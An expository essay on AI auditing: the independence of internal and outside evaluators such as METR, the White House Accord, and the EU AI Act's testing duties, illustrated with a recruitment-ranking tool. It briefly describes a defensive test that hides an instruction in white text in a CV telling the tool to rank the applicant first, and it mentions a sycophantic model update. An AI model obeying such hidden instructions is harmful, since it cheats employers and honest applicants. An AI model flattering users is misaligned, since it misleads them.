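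In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles they identified during scoping, then agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They write a summary and file the documents together so that a later auditor can trace each decision. They may also conclude that the bank shouldn't launch the chatbot.

The order is the most useful part of the method, because starting from the company's promises shows which of them nobody tests. Auditors who had done this at OpenAI in early 2025 would have read in the Model Spec that the model should avoid sycophancy, looked for a matching evaluation and found none. Raji and colleagues admit that auditing is slow, methodical work that conflicts with the usual pace of AI development. They illustrate the procedure with invented products, so the paper shows how an audit could run but has no evidence that it prevents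 harm.

### Can internal testers judge their employer's product?

The argument against relying on them has four premises:

1. Internal testers depend on their employer for pay and promotion, and often own its shares.
2. Test results leave room for judgement about what to measure, what counts as a pass and how to describe a doubtful result.
3. People with a stake in the outcome tend to use that room in their employer's favour.
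4. Nobody outside the company can see enough of the evidence to correct them.

If all four are true, the public has little reason to trust a company's verdict on its own product, however skilled its testers are.

The testers' financial interest is hard to dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that company employees stand to gain much more from going faster than outsiders do. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic treats financial interest as a concern for outsiders too, since it says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. The evidence also leaves room for judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's staff how to combine them.

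The evidence that testers use this discretion to favour their employer is more mixed. At JPMorgan, reviewers seem to have hurried because traders wanted a model approved. But OpenAI's Model Behavior team objected to an update that users liked, and the company launched it anyway. The people who made the estimate in Anthropic's August report were also fairly candid. They acknowledged in the private version that the speed-up might exceed two, but the public wording left this out. Because the staff closest to the evidence raised the doubt at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence of bias is stronger for companies' public verdicts than for their testers' work.

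Insiders also know things that no assessor would think to ask about, such as which tests the team dropped after disappointing results, which numbers came from a hastily written script and which warning everybody ignores. Von Arx wants assessors to interview employees because they "help you find your blind spots". One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more, a change no benchmark would have revealed.

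Insiders' impressions still need checking. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about two. Both estimates could be accurate, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run.

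#### Outsiders depend on the company too

An outside assessor has a different kind of stake, because it needs the company to grant it access again next year. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one member of the assessment team a job. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

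Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it were subject to the rules for financial auditors.

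This is too harsh about METR's independence. An assessor that was just being friendly would hardly have published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, or corrected its public wording six months later. But Gyges is right about authority, and Amodei's comparison with banks fails on this point. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, because the supervisor's powers come from law. METR has the expertise that effective challenge requires and a good deal of the independence, but its influence comes mostly from what it can publish, which can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop it from releasing a model.

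Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that outside scientists can judge whether an evaluator did a good job and companies find it harder to pick friendly evaluators. About six weeks after that essay, the redactions in METR's report showed how much the need for a company's consent limits this approach. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

Under Transluce's agreement, a more modest option, OpenAI can remove confidential material from the public report, but the unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board would then have the complete evidence, and outsiders would still know the conclusion. If the board also had internal auditors, they could follow up on each finding after the six weeks ended. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments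 may have little effect if companies give them little weight in decisions. A permanent employee is better placed to notice when that happens.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary and, according to Anthropic's summary, include partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

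These deadlines specify when a company must have an auditor, but not what the auditor may see or publish, or how independent it must be. "Auditors or evaluators" also leaves open whether the outsiders will check compliance or test models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord, which he finds plausible. If so, six weeks with a few models and a list of approved contacts would satisfy the same pledge as METR's much broader access at Anthropic. Hiring an accounting firm to confirm that the company has a safety team would presumably satisfy it too.

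The internal safety teams raise a similar question. A team that reports to the board's risk committee and can delay a launch would be a real second line, whereas one that reports to the head of product would mostly give advice. The deadlines apply to either kind of team and don't include a third line. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so in January they will have contracts but no agreed standard to audit against.

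## What the EU AI Act asks of teams that build or use AI

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the White House Accord. It applies to any provider that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of its testing duties concern high-risk systems, which include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment.

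Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose which fifth of its store manager applicants to interview. The software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk rules because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but that exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as this one does.

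### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems such as the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

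A tool that is on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without taking on those duties, and its customers are exempt too. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The exemption gives vendors a reason not to retrain a model that needs it, because a significant change would bring in all the duties at once.

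### The provider's work

The European Commission publishes the amended texts of *Article 9*, on risk management, and *Article 17*, on quality management. These and five other articles contain most of the software company's obligations. The Act doesn't assign the work to job titles, so the third column lists the people most likely to do it.

| Duty | Task | Likely owner | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
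| Risk management (Article 9) | List how the tool could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and test against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand | Product manager and lead data scientist | Risk register, test plan, results, decision on residual risk |
| Data (Article 10) | Check that training and test data suit the purpose, and look for bias | Data scientists | Account of the data's origin, gaps and bias tests |
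| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Measure errors, try unusual inputs and attack the tool | Machine-learning engineers and security specialists | Test reports, accuracy figures in the instructions for use |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Write procedures for testing, changes and incidents, and name who is responsible for each | Head of quality or compliance | Written procedures and an accountability framework |
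| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe how the tool works and how the team tested it | Lead engineer | A file that the company keeps for ten years |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Check the procedures, the file and the development process against the Act | Compliance manager | Signed declaration of conformity |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on how the tool performs for customers | Data scientist or operations team | Monitoring plan, performance records |

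#### Choosing a threshold

Before the launch, the company must test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, so the data scientists have to decide what counts as one.

They might ask experienced recruiters to read 8,000 past applications without seeing the tool's scores. Suppose the recruiters judge 1,000 men and 400 women to be qualified. The tool puts 850 of those men (85%) and 328 of those women (82%) in the top fifth. The gap is three percentage points, within the limit of five that the team had set.

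With samples of this size, the margin of error on the gap is about 4.4 points, so the true gap could be as large as 7.4 points. The tool passes if the five-point limit applies to the measured gap, but fails if the team must be 95% confident that the true gap is below five points. Passing the stricter test at the same rates would take nearly five times as many applications. Article 9 doesn't specify which version to use, so a data scientist who writes "gap of no more than five points" in the test plan has made a legal decision, probably without noticing.

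After the tests and repairs, the company must judge the residual risk acceptable. The article doesn't specify who makes that judgement, but the accountability framework under Article 17 must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. It could, for example, make the lead data scientist responsible for the test report and the head of product responsible for accepting the residual risk. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has about seven pages on this framework and about one on documentation.

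#### Data for training and for finding bias

According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Past hiring decisions are a plentiful source of data for a ranking tool, but if managers used to favour men, a model trained on their decisions would learn to do the same. This bias would count as accuracy on a test set with the same labels, so the team needed recruiters to judge the applications afresh.

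Checking for bias also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Ethnic origin and disability are among the special categories of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Under Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, a provider may use such data to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data aren't adequate. It must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After that, the written results may be the only remaining evidence of the test. Deployers may now use such data for this purpose on similar terms, so the supermarket chain could check its own shortlists, though it doesn't have to.

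#### Odd inputs and hidden instructions

Under Article 15, the tool must perform consistently throughout its life. The engineers could submit the same CV as plain text and as a two-column PDF, and check that the score barely changes. They should also imitate a dishonest applicant. If the tool uses a language model, they could hide an instruction to rank the candidate first in white text on a white background. This is a form of the prompt injection that Microsoft's red team tries on email assistants.

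The company has to state the tool's accuracy in its instructions for use and upload those instructions to a public EU database. A buyer can then compare the 85% and 82% with a rival's figures, as long as both companies measured the same thing.

#### The provider checks itself

Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor. The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation, and checks that the development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool.

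This procedure doesn't require anyone to rerun a test. The engineer who built the tool could also check it, whereas US bank guidance makes independence a condition of effective challenge. A careful company would assign the checking to someone from another team and let them repeat at least the most important tests.

Small providers may use a simplified documentation form and simplify parts of their quality system. A bank that built a ranking tool could rely on its existing governance rules to meet most of Article 17, but not the requirements on risk management, monitoring or incident reporting.

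#### After the sale

The monitoring plan belongs in the technical file. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, which leaves companies three months before the duty begins. The software company will probably need its contracts to cover monitoring, since the supermarket chain holds the data on who applied and whom it hired. If the tool causes a serious incident, which can include unlawful discrimination, the provider must normally report it within 15 days of learning of it.

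### The deployer's work

Article 26 sets the supermarket chain's main duties.

| Task | Likely owner | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool as the instructions describe | Head of recruitment | Internal procedure |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it | Head of recruitment | Training records, list of overruled rankings |
| Check that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative | Human resources analyst | Data checks |
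| Monitor the tool, suspend it if it seems to pose a risk, and report the problem | Data analyst and a named manager | Monitoring results, notices to the vendor and the authority |
| Keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months | IT department | The logs |
| Tell workers and applicants that it uses the tool | Human resources staff | Copies of the notices |

Oversight is harder than it looks in the table. If 200 people apply and recruiters read only the top 40 applications, they may notice a weak candidate the tool ranked too high, but they will never see a good one it ranked 120th. An analyst should regularly give a recruiter a random sample of the other 160 applications to judge without seeing the scores. The recruiter also needs permission to add people to the shortlist, because someone who can only approve the tool's list has no real authority over it.

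If the instructions show that the software company tested the tool only on applications for management jobs, the supermarket chain shouldn't use it to hire warehouse staff without first asking the company for evidence that it works for warehouse jobs.

### When a buyer becomes a provider

A company that adapts a bought system can take on all of the provider's duties. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces the rule, which has three triggers. Under one, the supermarket chain becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the ranking tool, for instance to offer it to franchisees. Under another, it becomes a provider if it makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the tool's purpose. Retraining the tool on the chain's own past hires could qualify, unless the vendor had planned for customers to do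 so. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

A company also becomes a provider if it turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, which is the remaining trigger and the easiest to miss. Freshfields gives the example of putting a chatbot to a high-risk use. A data scientist at the supermarket chain could connect a general-purpose chatbot to the applications inbox in an afternoon and tell it to rank the candidates. The chain would then have to meet every obligation in the provider's table for a system whose inner workings it can't see.

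The original vendor normally has to help. Since the Omnibus, this explicitly includes providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing where these are relevant, and authorities can fine a vendor that refuses. The vendor is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the data scientist should read the chatbot's terms of use before building anything.

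According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a team that modifies the underlying language model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Training a large model further on a few thousand CVs would use far less than that, but the ranking tool built on it would still be high-risk.

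### The makers of the most capable models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have separate duties for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, its provider must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, which is a form of red-teaming. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

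These evaluations test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They don't show whether a hiring tool built on the same model treats women fairly.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Before release, they must submit a report covering their risk analysis, safeguards and any outside evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

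The Code is more specific than Article 17 about who does what inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses four responsibilities that each signatory has to assign:

- Oversight, which suits a committee of the board.
- Ownership, which suits the heads of research and product, whose work creates the risk.
- Support and monitoring, which suits a chief risk officer who doesn't run research or product.
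- Assurance, which suits the head of internal audit.

This is close to the three lines model with a board above it. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The computing power matters because a safety team can't run its evaluations without time on the company's chips.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators for some models. Partnership on AI welcomes this in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* as a way to bring in wider expertise and build trust. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work, but it could also exempt a company whose terms are so restrictive that good evaluators turn it down.

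### One harmonised standard so far

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can use a different method, but it then has to justify it.

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard is ready and the others are in development. The Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models. Following the Code of Practice doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity, meaning the legal assumption that it complies with the Act, that following a harmonised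 standard would.

The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, announced its publication in July 2026, and the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* says the draft turns Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that a company can put in place and audit.

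The standards on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity are missing, so it is hard to accept the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that EN 18286 "changes everything". The software company can now find out how to organise its testing procedures, but it has no harmonised standard to help it decide whether a five-point gap between men and women is too large.

These standards will shape what counts as adequate testing, so it matters who writes them and how. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for a more open process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her inquiry had closed two days earlier without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026).

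### Does self-assessment reward paperwork?

Critics of self-assessment object that a provider can comply by producing good documents about a mediocre product. The software company chooses the metric and the threshold, judges the remaining risk acceptable, checks its own file and signs the declaration. If it had allowed a gap of 15 points between men and women, it would have passed more easily, with an equally tidy file. A small company with careful engineers and messy records could fare worse than a careless one with a large compliance department. The quality management standard appeared first, which does nothing to weaken the objection.

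Defenders can reply that a written threshold makes it possible to prove a later failure. The ranking tool's instructions state that 82% of qualified women reach the shortlist. Suppose that a year later the supermarket chain's recruiters read a random sample of applications and find 300 qualified women, of whom the tool shortlisted 210, or 70%. If the true rate were still 82%, a sample of that size would usually give a result between 78% and 86%, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. Without the published figure, the vendor could have claimed that 70% was normal.

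Others can also use the record. National authorities can demand the test file, and a provider that has broken its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through those authorities. In a discrimination case, EU law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, and a 12-point shortfall for women would help establish such facts.

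This works only if somebody checks for problems. The supermarket chain found the shortfall because its recruiters read rejected applications, which Article 26 doesn't explicitly require. The chain could have deleted its logs after six months, before most applicants suspected anything. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but has no right under the Act to see the vendor's test file.

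The reply is also weaker against a vendor that promised very little. A tool with a 12-point gap and a 15-point limit has met its own threshold, so an authority would have to show that the limit was unsuitable for choosing employees. That is a reasonable case, but it would be much easier to make with a harmonised standard on testing. Self-assessment with written thresholds therefore works fairly well for catching vendors that miss their own thresholds, but poorly for catching those that set lenient ones. Until the missing standards are published, buyers have the most leverage over vendors with lenient thresholds. The supermarket chain can ask for the threshold, the date the vendor set it and the number of applications behind each result, and buy from someone else if the vendor won't answer.
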